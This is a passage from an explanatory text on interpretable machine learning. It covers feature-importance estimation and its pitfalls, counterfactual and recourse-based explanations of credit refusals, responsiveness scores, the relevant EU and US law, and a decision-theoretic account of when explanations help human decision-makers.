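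They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. When several genes are strongly correlated, a Lasso model tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. For each gene, Chen and colleagues averaged the size of its attributions over many patients, then ranked the genes by this average. With both kinds of attribution, they found more of the 40 genes than they would have with a random order. Counting down to any position in the list, the observational ranking contained more of them than the interventional one.

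The observational ranking did better because it shifts some credit from the chosen gene to correlated genes that the model dropped. To get the same effect without observational attributions, Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, which adds a second penalty that spreads the model's weight over correlated genes. Interventional attributions of this model recovered the true genes about as well as observational attributions of the Lasso. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

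The observational ranking did better in this experiment because it compensated for the mistakes of the Lasso. People often cite the experiment as evidence that observational attributions are the right estimand for questions about data, but it supports only this narrower conclusion. For the optimal predictor, which is the sum of the 40 genes, interventional attributions would be nonzero for exactly those 40, while observational attributions would give some credit to many of the other 960. The result is a good reason to use the observational ranking when the model is doubtful and the aim is a list of candidates for the laboratory, where a missed gene may be worse than a false lead, but it doesn't justify reporting every gene with a nonzero score as a discovery. The simulated response was also a simple sum, and genes that act only in combination would be harder to find with any linear model.

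### Equally accurate models that disagree

The lender's model and its replacement are equally accurate but rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The effect is a problem only for questions about the data. It occurs because the training data are a sample and because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights of a neural network.

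One response is to calculate a feature's importance in every model that performs almost as well as the best one and report the range. In the lending example, the permutation importance of credit history is 6.48 in the lender's model ($1.8\,x_1$) and 0 in the replacement ($1.8\,x_2$). A range that includes both values is accurate but not very informative. Other researchers average the scores instead.

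Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that it is better to average the models' predictions first and then explain the combined model. They show that, for leave-one-covariate-out,

$$\text{estimated score} - \text{true score} = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + \text{sampling error}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the model's error in excess of the optimal predictor's, and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ is the same for the model trained without the feature. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of records $n$ grows. For flexible models the excess error often shrinks more slowly, so it dominates. Averaging the scores of many models can't remove it, because each score contains it. Averaging the predictions makes the model itself more accurate.

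Suppose that, in the lending example, a training method always keeps just one feature, chosen at random. Two runs produce the models $1.8\,x_1$ and $1.8\,x_2$, each with an error of 0.36 beyond the noise. If the economist removes credit history and trains again, both runs produce $1.8\,x_2$, whose error is also 0.36. Credit history therefore scores $0.36 - 0.36 = 0$ for every model, and savings score 0 by the same calculation. The average score is 0 for both features, although each has a true value of 0.36.

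Averaging the predictions instead gives $0.9\,(x_1 + x_2)$. Its error beyond the noise is $0.1^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(X_1 + X_2) = 0.01 \times 3.6 = 0.036$. Without credit history the error is 0.36 as before, so the score is 0.324, which is close to the truth.

In simulations with 20 features, Paillard and colleagues found that explaining the combined model gave more accurate leave-one-covariate-out and SAGE scores and better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. It made little difference for conditional importance, because that method uses the same model on both sides of the subtraction and most of the excess error cancels.

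They also applied the idea to 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to find blood proteins associated with body mass index. From 2,922 proteins they kept the 50 with the strongest linear association and trained ten boosted decision tree models. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the single models. Explaining the combined model and averaging the scores of the single models both identified leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, and other known markers of obesity. Two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out clearly only in the combined model, because their error bars largely overlapped zero in the averaged scores.

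Other studies had already linked both proteins to insulin and body fat, which makes the result more credible. However, the ten models had very different settings and were probably not equally good, so part of the gain may come from reducing the influence of a few bad ones. The initial selection also evaluated each protein separately, so it would have discarded any that matter only in combination. And averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

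### How uncertain a score is

Importance scores need confidence intervals like any other estimate, but researchers first have to decide which quantity the interval is for. Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets. Model importance concerns one fitted model, so even a narrow interval for it may give no information about the world. Learner importance concerns a training method and covers the variation between the models it would produce from different samples. Importance for the data-generating process concerns the optimal predictor, which researchers approximate by combining and tuning many strong models.

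In their own example, the permutation importance of $X_2$ with boosted decision trees was 0.0011, measured as a loss of explained variance, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The true value is zero, but the interval correctly reflects this training method's slight use of $X_2$. With leave-one-covariate-out and a random forest, the noise feature $X_4$ had a score of 0.004 and a p-value below $10^{-32}$. That test compares the errors of two particular forests, which can differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the information in a feature. A scientist who looked only at the p-value would have wrongly concluded that $X_4$ helps predict the outcome.

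A test designed for the conditional question did better. It replaces a feature with an artificial substitute that has the same relationship to the other features but no further connection with the outcome, then checks whether the model's error rises. The p-values for $X_2$ and $X_4$ were 0.11 and 0.40, so the test found no significant effect for either, and it clearly detected the two real effects. The test depends on good substitutes, which were easy to make here because the features followed a normal distribution.

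Researchers should calculate all of these measures on data that the model hasn't seen, because a model that has memorised its training data appears to rely on noise. If they train on many overlapping subsamples, the results are not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval is much too narrow. The package includes a correction, which improves the intervals without making them exact. Testing many features also produces false discoveries by chance. Among the 960 irrelevant genes in the leukaemia experiment, a valid test at the 5% level would flag about 48. Researchers can control either the probability of any false discovery, which suits a confirmatory study, or the expected share of discoveries that are false, which is often enough in an exploratory study.

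*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that neither xplainfi nor the other main R package for conditional Shapley values provides intervals with established coverage for conditional SAGE. Burk and colleagues left out the intervals that the inventors of SAGE had suggested because nobody knows how often those intervals contain the true value.

### Why importance does not establish causes

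Every quantity in this section is a property of the joint distribution of features and outcome, and many different causal processes can produce the same distribution. Laura's curve shows what maths grade to expect from students with a given Portuguese grade, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their maths, or whether a particular student would have done better with tutoring at a younger age.

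A feature can be important for prediction without having any causal effect. Ewald and colleagues point out that symptoms help to predict a disease, but treating the symptoms does not cure it. A cause can also have an importance of zero. In their simulation with five features, $X_4$ was a noisy copy of $X_3$, and the outcome depended on $X_4$. If the simulation is read as a causal process, $X_3$ affects the outcome through $X_4$. But $X_3$ adds nothing to the prediction once $X_4$ is known, so its true importance under leave-one-covariate-out is zero. A health researcher who used that method to look for causes could dismiss smoking because the model already contained a measurement of lung damage.

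A model can help estimate a causal effect when knowledge from outside the data supplies the missing assumptions. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions a case in which the ordinary partial dependence plot of the optimal predictor shows the average effect of changing a feature. This holds, roughly, when the other features account for everything that influences both that feature and the outcome, and include nothing that the feature itself affects.

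In the lending example, suppose that credit history influences savings but savings do not influence credit history, and that nothing unmeasured affects both savings and repayment. Then the ordinary curve is right, and one more unit of savings raises repayment by 1. The conditional curve, with its slope of 1.8, would overstate the effect. Suppose instead that saving more improves a person's credit history, and that this accounts for the whole correlation between savings and credit history. Then one more unit of savings also raises credit history by 0.8, and repayment rises by 1.8. The records, the optimal predictor and all the importance scores are the same in both cases.

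## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Someone who has just been refused a loan can't run the lender's model and seldom cares what the lender's records show about borrowers in general. They have a letter from the lender and may have a legal right to an explanation. The explanation should depend on what they want to do next, because the facts that help someone correct a mistake may not help them get a loan next year.

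### What a decision subject may want

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) names three purposes of American refusal notices: exposing discrimination, letting people correct false information, and supporting recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things within their power. European law puts more weight on the chance to contest a decision. Many people also just want to understand what happened.

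| What the person wants | Typical question | Explanation that helps |
|---|---|---|
| To understand | "How did you arrive at this?" | The data used, the score, the cut-off, and what lowered the score |
| To correct an error | "Did you have my details right?" | Every recorded value that the model used, and where it came from |
| To detect discrimination | "Would you have approved a man with my record?" | The effect of changing the protected feature, and approval rates for different groups |
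| To contest | "Is this a fair rule, and did you follow it?" | The rule, the lender's justification for it, and what would have changed the result |
| To get a better result | "What can I do now?" | Changes that are possible for this person and would lead to approval |

A list of the most influential features is a poor way to find errors. In the lending example, the model $1.8\,x_1$ gave an applicant with a credit history of −1 a score below the cut-off of −0.9. Suppose the lender had looked up someone else's file and the applicant's true credit history is −0.4. The correct score is −0.72, so the lender should have approved the loan. The list would include the incorrect feature here because the model uses only one. With forty features, the error may be far down the list, and if the applicant narrowly missed the cut-off, a small error in a minor feature can change the decision. The applicant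 therefore needs to see all the values. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them, and to give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

Discrimination is harder to detect from a single letter. The lender can change the entry for sex in one woman's record and report that the score stays the same, but the model may still rely on proxies for sex. Comparing approval rates requires records of many applicants, which an individual doesn't have. An explanation may give someone reason to suspect discrimination, but an auditor or a court usually has to determine whether it occurred.

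A person can need different information to contest a decision than to obtain a better one. For example, an applicant's age may be central to a complaint, but it is useless in advice because the applicant can't change it.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the output to be different. The usual way to find one is to search for the closest input that would have led to approval:

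$$x^{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq t$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $t$ is the cut-off and $d$ measures the distance between two records. Suppose the lender replaces its model with the more accurate $x_1 + x_2$, which also uses savings, and keeps the cut-off of −0.9. The applicant with −1 on both features now scores −2 and needs another 1.1 points. If $d$ is the straight-line distance, the closest approved record is (−0.45, −0.45), which raises both features by 0.55. If $d$ adds up the changes instead, every way of dividing the 1.1 points between the features is equally close. The advice therefore depends on the choice of distance, which is not part of the model.

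The formula also ignores what the applicant can do. Recourse requires an action $a$ from the set $A(x)$ of changes that are possible for this person:

$$\text{there is an } a \in A(x) \text{ such that } f(x + a) \geq t$$

If the applicant can't improve their credit history in time, they have to raise their savings from −1 to 0.1. If they can save at most 1 more unit, they have no recourse, although the counterfactual explanation is still correct.

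Cheon and colleagues describe several kinds of limit on $A(x)$. Nobody can change their age at will. A record of having made a recent payment can appear but not disappear. The number of late payments has to be a whole number, and a person must be listed as exactly one of owner, tenant or other. Features can also constrain each other, since someone without a savings account can't have a savings balance, and someone who adds three years to their account history will also be three years older. To include such side effects, they write the new record as

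$$x' = x + v + z(v)$$

where $v$ is a deliberate change to one feature and $z(v)$ is whatever changes as a result. An expert can state these limits in ordinary language, and a program can then convert them into constraints for its search.

### The responsiveness score

A lender often sends only a list of features, without amounts. For such lists, Cheon and colleagues propose ranking each feature by a responsiveness score, the probability that a random possible change to that feature alone would lead to approval:

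$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains the possible changes to feature $j$, along with their side effects. If the set is small, a program can try every change and count the successes. Otherwise it tries a random sample of them.

Their small example has three features: the number of existing loans, whether the applicant has a guarantor, and age. A 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has the record (3, 0, 24), and the model predicts that they won't repay. In the example, they can pay off loans or find a guarantor, but they can't change their age.

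| Record after the change | Feature changed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 24) | Loans | Approval |
| (1, 0, 24) | Loans | Refusal |
| (0, 0, 24) | Loans | Approval |
| (3, 1, 24) | Guarantor | Approval |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so its score is 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature leads to approval, so its score is 1. Age cannot be changed, so its score is 0.

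The example also shows that a responsive feature is not always enough. The lender again refuses an applicant who reads "number of loans" and pays off two, even though they have done more than someone who pays off one. People don't choose changes at random, so 2/3 is not this person's chance of success. A guarantor would certainly work, but the applicant may not know anyone willing to be one. Cheon and colleagues accept that their scores are upper bounds when the limits include only what is impossible for everyone. They suggest that a lender could also ask applicants what they can change, or weight the changes by difficulty.

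If every feature has a score of 0, either the person has to change several features at once or no possible change would help. In another example, a lender trains a model on 160 past applicants, using only whether a person is 60 or older and whether they have savings of at least 60,000.

| Aged 60 or over | Savings of at least 60,000 | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
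| No | No | 40 | 10 | Refusal |
| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approval |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Refusal |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Refusal |

In each row, the model predicts whichever outcome was more common. It refuses everyone aged 60 or over, including people like the 20 in the last two rows who repaid. Applicants in this age group can change their savings, but doing so would not change the prediction.

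Shapley values would still attribute half of the refusal to savings. The model approves 40 of the 160 applicants, so its average output is 0.25. For an applicant who is over 60 and has little saved, either fact alone guarantees a refusal. Whichever feature is added first lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, and the other changes nothing, so each gets an attribution of −0.125. The interventional and observational versions give the same result here. This is a reasonable description of the model, because each fact was sufficient for the refusal. But a letter that gave "insufficient savings" as one of two equal reasons could lead a 65-year-old to save 60,000 and still be refused.

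### Reasons without recourse

Cheon and colleagues tested how often this problem occurs with realistic credit data. They used three public data sets: home equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, a German credit data set, and data from a competition called Give Me Some Credit. They converted the features into discrete categories so that a program could check every possible change. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted decision trees on 80% of each data set. For everyone a model refused, they wrote notices that listed up to four features, the number that the American consumer finance regulator recommends. They compared several ways of choosing those features: SHAP, LIME, versions of both that exclude features nobody can change, and responsiveness.

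The next table gives the results for logistic regression. Every percentage below the second row is a share of the refused applicants.

| | FICO | German | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data set | 5,842 | 1,000 | 120,268 |
| Refused | 56.1% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Could succeed by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Could succeed only by changing several | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
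| Could not succeed by any change | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| LIME notice lists at least one responsive feature | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
| SHAP notice lists at least one responsive feature | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| SHAP notice without unchangeable features lists at least one | 29.7% | 34.9% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP notices listed no responsive feature, meaning one that the applicant could change on its own to get approval. Cheon and colleagues call such notices "reasons without recourse". Much of this failure would occur with any feature ranking, because 59% of refused applicants could not get approval by changing just one feature. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed at least one responsive feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. On the German data, where only 9 of the 36 features can change, SHAP listed no responsive feature for anyone, although three quarters of refused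 applicants had one.

Removing unchangeable features raised the share of useful SHAP notices on the FICO data by only seven percentage points. A feature can be changeable and have a large attribution, even though no possible change to it would be enough to reach the cut-off.

Notices based on responsiveness listed only features whose change could reverse the decision. The method leaves out every feature with a score of 0 by definition, so this result doesn't test the method, just as the LendingClub experiment didn't test interventional attributions. The share of people with no recourse, meaning that no change could help them, is more informative, and it varied with the model. On the FICO data, it was 22.2% with logistic regression, 31.3% with a random forest and 53.1% with boosted trees. A lender could consider this share when choosing among models of similar accuracy. The true shares are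 probably higher, because the study included only the limits on changing features that apply to everyone.

The proposal's weakness is that, on the FICO data with logistic regression, the other 59% of refused applicants would get no list of features. Cheon and colleagues suggest telling people when they would have to change several features together. For people whom no change could help, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. Withholding a misleading list makes sense if the only purpose is recourse. But someone whom the model will always refuse may have the best reason to complain, and they can't contest a rule they haven't been told about. A better notice would tell them that no change open to them would alter the result, and name the features responsible. Cheon and colleagues accept that attributions may correctly identify the main factors in a prediction.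 Their results show that attributions are the wrong basis for advice, but not whether they describe the model well.

A second experiment used the original continuous values of the Give Me Some Credit data. Boosted trees refused 23,459 people, and a program tried 500 random changes to each changeable feature. SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of notices, but changing it could lead to approval in only 20.6% of these. In 10.7% of cases, only a lower income would have worked. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Another was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, refuse them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%.

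An applicant who sees only the name of a feature would naturally assume that more income and less debt are better. Fewer than 7% of notices based on SHAP or LIME listed even one feature for which any large enough change in the expected direction would reverse the decision, and none listed only such features. A lender can avoid part of the problem by using a linear model, in which raising a given feature always moves the score in the same direction. Otherwise the lender has to specify how much to change each feature and in which direction, which makes the notice a counterfactual explanation restricted to possible changes.

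### Changing the prediction and improving the outcome

The applicant who could get a loan by earning less would hardly become more likely to repay it. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023), König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real-world outcome it predicts also changes. Recommending an action that achieves only acceptance amounts to advising the applicant to game the model.

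The lending example shows how the two can differ. Repayment is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, and the lender again uses $f(x) = 1.8\,x_1$ with a cut-off of −0.9. Suppose credit history and savings both affect repayment but not each other. Assume also that they are correlated because of a common cause, such as steady work, which affects repayment only through them. The applicant starts with −1 on both features, which gives a score of −1.8 and an expected repayment of −2.

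| Action | New score | Decision | New expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve credit history by 0.5 | −0.9 | Approval | −1.5 |
| Increase savings by 0.5 | −1.8 | Refusal | −1.5 |
| Raise the recorded credit history by 0.5 without changing anything else | −0.9 | Approval | −2 |

The first two actions make the applicant equally likely to repay, but only one leads to approval. The third leads to approval without making the applicant more likely to repay. An applicant might do this by exploiting a quirk in how a credit agency calculates its figures.

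The model overestimates repayment even after a real improvement in credit history. It predicts a repayment of −0.9 because past borrowers with a credit history of −0.5 had average savings of −0.4. This applicant deliberately raised their credit history to the same level but still has savings of −1. The lender has approved someone it would refuse if it knew their expected repayment, and the applicant may end up with a debt they can't pay.

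König and colleagues propose choosing actions by their causal effect on the real outcome, and using a predictor that remains accurate after people act. Under the assumptions above, $x_1 + x_2$ is such a predictor. If the applicant raises both features by 0.55, the score and the expected repayment both rise to −0.9, so the improvement also leads to approval. But the prediction would still be wrong for someone who changed only what the lender records.

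This approach requires causal knowledge, which the records alone can't supply. If saving more also improved a person's credit history, the second action in the table would raise the score as well. A responsiveness score needs much less information, because it depends only on the model and what the person can change. Cheon and colleagues include side effects on other features, but their method doesn't estimate whether the applicant would repay.

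If an applicant asks how to change a lender's decision, the lender should tell them what would work. Advice that improves their finances but leaves them below the cut-off would be misleading. But the applicant also has an interest in being able to repay, and the lender has good reason to change a model that approves people who don't repay. Advice based on the old model would stop working once the model changes. So when the lender knows that a change would affect only the score, it should tell the applicant.

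### Whether an explanation gives the decision-maker's reasons

Refusal letters usually use the word "reasons", and in ordinary life a reason is more than a cause. Someone who takes an umbrella because they expect rain sees the rain as counting in favour of taking it. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explanation methods can't show a model's reasons in this sense. Zerilli had argued that they do, as had Baum and colleagues.

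Graff considers two families of theories about reasons. On causal and dispositional theories, an agent's reason is a state that leads to the action and involves an attitude about what counts in favour of it. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could provide such an attitude. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. The explainer must then be able to say why the decision-maker thought a consideration was relevant, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions. It is better to treat the output of such methods as a causal explanation, because talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on models too much.

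The case of the applicant with an income of 4,100 supports this argument. The model would have approved them on a lower income. This causal statement is informative because it reveals a peculiarity of the model, but it makes no sense as a reason, since no lender thinks that earning more counts against a borrower. Someone who took it for the lender's reason would look for a policy that doesn't exist.

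A defender of reasons could point out that the lender, not the model, makes the decision. The lender wants its money back and believes that people with low scores often fail to repay, so it could truthfully say: "We refused you because your score was below our cut-off, and many people with such scores don't repay." An attribution or a counterfactual explanation can then add what lowered the score. But this doesn't support the claim that Graff rejects, because the reasons come from the people who chose the model and the cut-off, and the explanation method contributes only a causal detail.

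The objection matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision, because they need to ask why a feature should count against them. A lender can easily explain why missed payments count, but an attribution doesn't include that explanation. If nobody at the lender can justify why a feature counts against someone, that alone is grounds for complaint. The objection matters little for recourse, because "you would be approved with two loans" is not a claim about anyone's reasons.

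### What European law requires

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not provided it. A different court, responsible for enforcing that decision, then asked what the company must do in practice.

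The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025, and its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the answer. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

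The words "actually applied" require an explanation that is faithful to the real procedure, so a plausible account of creditworthiness in general is not enough. Knowing which data the company used helps the customer find errors. The remark about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which the Court offers as one suitable form but doesn't require. The ruling also doesn't require the change to be one that the person could make, and it doesn't create a right to recourse. The purpose of the explanation is to let people understand and challenge the decision, and a counterfactual about age may be suitable for that.

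The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) connects the ruling to a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In that case the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency may therefore owe the explanation even though the phone operator turned the customer away. This makes counterfactual explanations difficult in practice, because the operator may set the cut-off and the agency may not know it.

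Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it applies even when a human makes the final decision with the system's help.

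It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment neither changes Article 86 nor lists it among the postponed provisions, so, read literally, the right already applies. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that, until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and Article 86 therefore does not cover any.

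Even after December 2027, the Act may not cover many existing systems. Under the amended text, it applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the rules take effect only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. For now, a refused applicant in Europe has a firmer basis for seeking an explanation in the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, if the decision was automated.

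### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants they refuse a list of the "principal reasons". Cheon and colleagues note that this duty is more than half a century old, so it predates the methods lenders now use to fulfil it. Lenders commonly calculate SHAP or LIME scores and turn the highest-scoring features into standard phrases. The law doesn't prescribe a method, and "principal reasons" could mean the largest contributions to a score, the lender's own grounds for refusing, or the things an applicant should change. Scores like SHAP and LIME address only the first meaning.

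The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, had issued two circulars on these notices, one in 2022 on decisions based on complex algorithms and one in 2023 on the use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that both were withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the withdrawal notice covered 67 documents. The CFPB withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. It did not dispute their content, and it said that it might reinstate some of them. Lenders must still give principal reasons, because the circulars only interpreted the statute, but they have lost an official account of how this duty applies to complex models.

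The CFPB has also amended its provisions on disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral disadvantages one group, in a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency no longer reads the Act as creating liability for disparate impact. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, including deliberately using a neutral feature as a proxy for a protected one.

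Under the old reading of the Act, an applicant could begin a case by showing unequal approval rates, whatever the lender had intended. Now the applicant has to show intent, which neither attributions nor approval rates can establish. At most they can show that a model depends on a suspicious feature. Proxies remain a concern. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that records of rent and employment can serve as proxies for unfair lending. It also notes that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. This tells applicants who want to correct an error whose records to check.

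Other guidance on models concerns how banks manage their own risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced their earlier guidance on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

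The OCC has since produced a separate framework for supervising banks' use of AI. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that this framework doesn't address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Refused applicants are already entitled to the principal reasons, so a new guarantee would add little unless it specified what the explanation must enable them to do. For example, a lender could satisfy a general duty to explain by listing four features, and the applicant might still be unable to correct an error, challenge the rule or get the loan.

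## Explaining a prediction to the person who must decide

A doctor, loan officer or caseworker who uses a model wants to make the right decision, whereas a refused applicant wants the decision changed. The person deciding has to judge how far to follow the model in each case. An explanation may help them notice a mistake in the model's prediction, but it may also persuade them to accept one they would otherwise have caught. Explanations for this audience should therefore be judged by whether they improve decisions, which even a faithful explanation may not do.

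### What better information is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this test into a calculation. They first describe the decision. The actions are what the person can do, and the states are the possible relevant facts that the person doesn't yet know. A utility is a number for how good each action is in each state, and the prior is the base rate of each state. In their main example, a doctor must decide whether a patient who may have a disease should have a biopsy.

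| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

The constant $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. The expected utility of a biopsy equals the probability of disease, so with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the doctor should order a biopsy whenever that probability is above 0.5.

A signal is anything the doctor can look at before choosing, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction or an explanation. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. On seeing a signal $v$, this agent works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's average result is

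$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a, s) \mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

An agent who knows only the base rate has to take the same action every time, and achieves

$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a, s)\bigr]$$

The value of information is the difference, $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. The best fixed policy is never to order a biopsy, which gives 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second have the disease. The ideal agent orders biopsies only for the first group and achieves $(0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6$, so the X-ray is worth 0.1.

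This value depends on the utilities as well as the image. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, because a missed disease was nearly as bad as a needless biopsy, the agent would order a biopsy for everyone with or without the X-ray, and the X-ray would be worth nothing. An explanation could not improve the decision either, because no information would change it.

### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioral value

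Guo and colleagues define three quantities, each of which can serve as the estimand of a study. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the features $X$:

$$R_X - R_\varnothing$$

It is the same for every explanation method, because it depends only on the decision and the data.

The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people don't already achieve. Let $A^H$ be the decisions they make without the explanation. The ideal agent now receives only these decisions and makes the best use of them, and the human-complementary value is

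$$R_X - R_{A^H}$$

The behavioral value is the change in people's actual results when they get the explanation. If $B$ is their average utility with the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ their average utility without it, the behavioral value is

$$B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$$

In the X-ray example, suppose a doctor sometimes misreads the images and, without an explanation, orders a biopsy for 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. An explanation raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 10%.

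| | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Best policy from the base rate alone | 0.500 |
| Doctor without the explanation | 0.525 |
| Doctor with the explanation | 0.570 |
| Ideal agent with the X-ray | 0.600 |

The theoretic value is 0.1. An ideal agent who saw only the doctor's original decisions could do no better than follow them, so the human-complementary value is $0.6 - 0.525 = 0.075$. The behavioral value is 0.045, which is 60% of the human-complementary value.

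A doctor may also know things that the data don't contain, such as how ill the patient looks. Guo and colleagues test for this by giving the ideal agent both the features and the doctor's decisions. If the agent does better than it does with the features alone, the doctor had private information, and the upper limit has to include it.

### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

One might expect the ideal agent to do better with an explanation than without one. Guo and colleagues prove that this never happens if the agent already has the features and the prediction. A method such as SHAP computes the explanation $z$ from the features $x$ and the prediction $\hat y$. Once these are fixed, $z$ has only one possible value, whether or not the patient has the disease. Learning it therefore can't change the probability of disease:

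$$p(s \mid x, \hat y, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat y)$$

The same probabilities lead to the same action, so the average utility is the same. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision.

By the same argument, the model's prediction is worthless to an ideal agent who has all of the model's inputs, yet predictions clearly help real doctors. An explanation computed in this way can still help people, but only those who don't extract everything the features contain. Studying explanations therefore always involves studying some human limitation, and it helps to specify that limitation.

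Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect decision-maker. Some people perceive the features inaccurately, like a doctor who misreads X-rays, and an explanation may make the same information easier for them to get. Others have accurate beliefs but choose inconsistently, and an explanation can help them judge whether to trust the prediction. A third group doesn't know how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome. These people can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, so an explanation helps them only if it contains direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

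The proof also assumes that the decision-maker has all the features the method uses to compute the explanation. A caseworker who gets a risk score and a list of reasons, but not the file, may learn new facts from the list.

### The biopsy example with real X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy utilities, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, to chest X-rays and hospital records from the public MIMIC data sets. Every X-ray is unique, so an ideal agent who matched images exactly could look up each patient's outcome. To prevent this, the researchers grouped similar images. They also checked that the agent did about equally well on records held back for testing.

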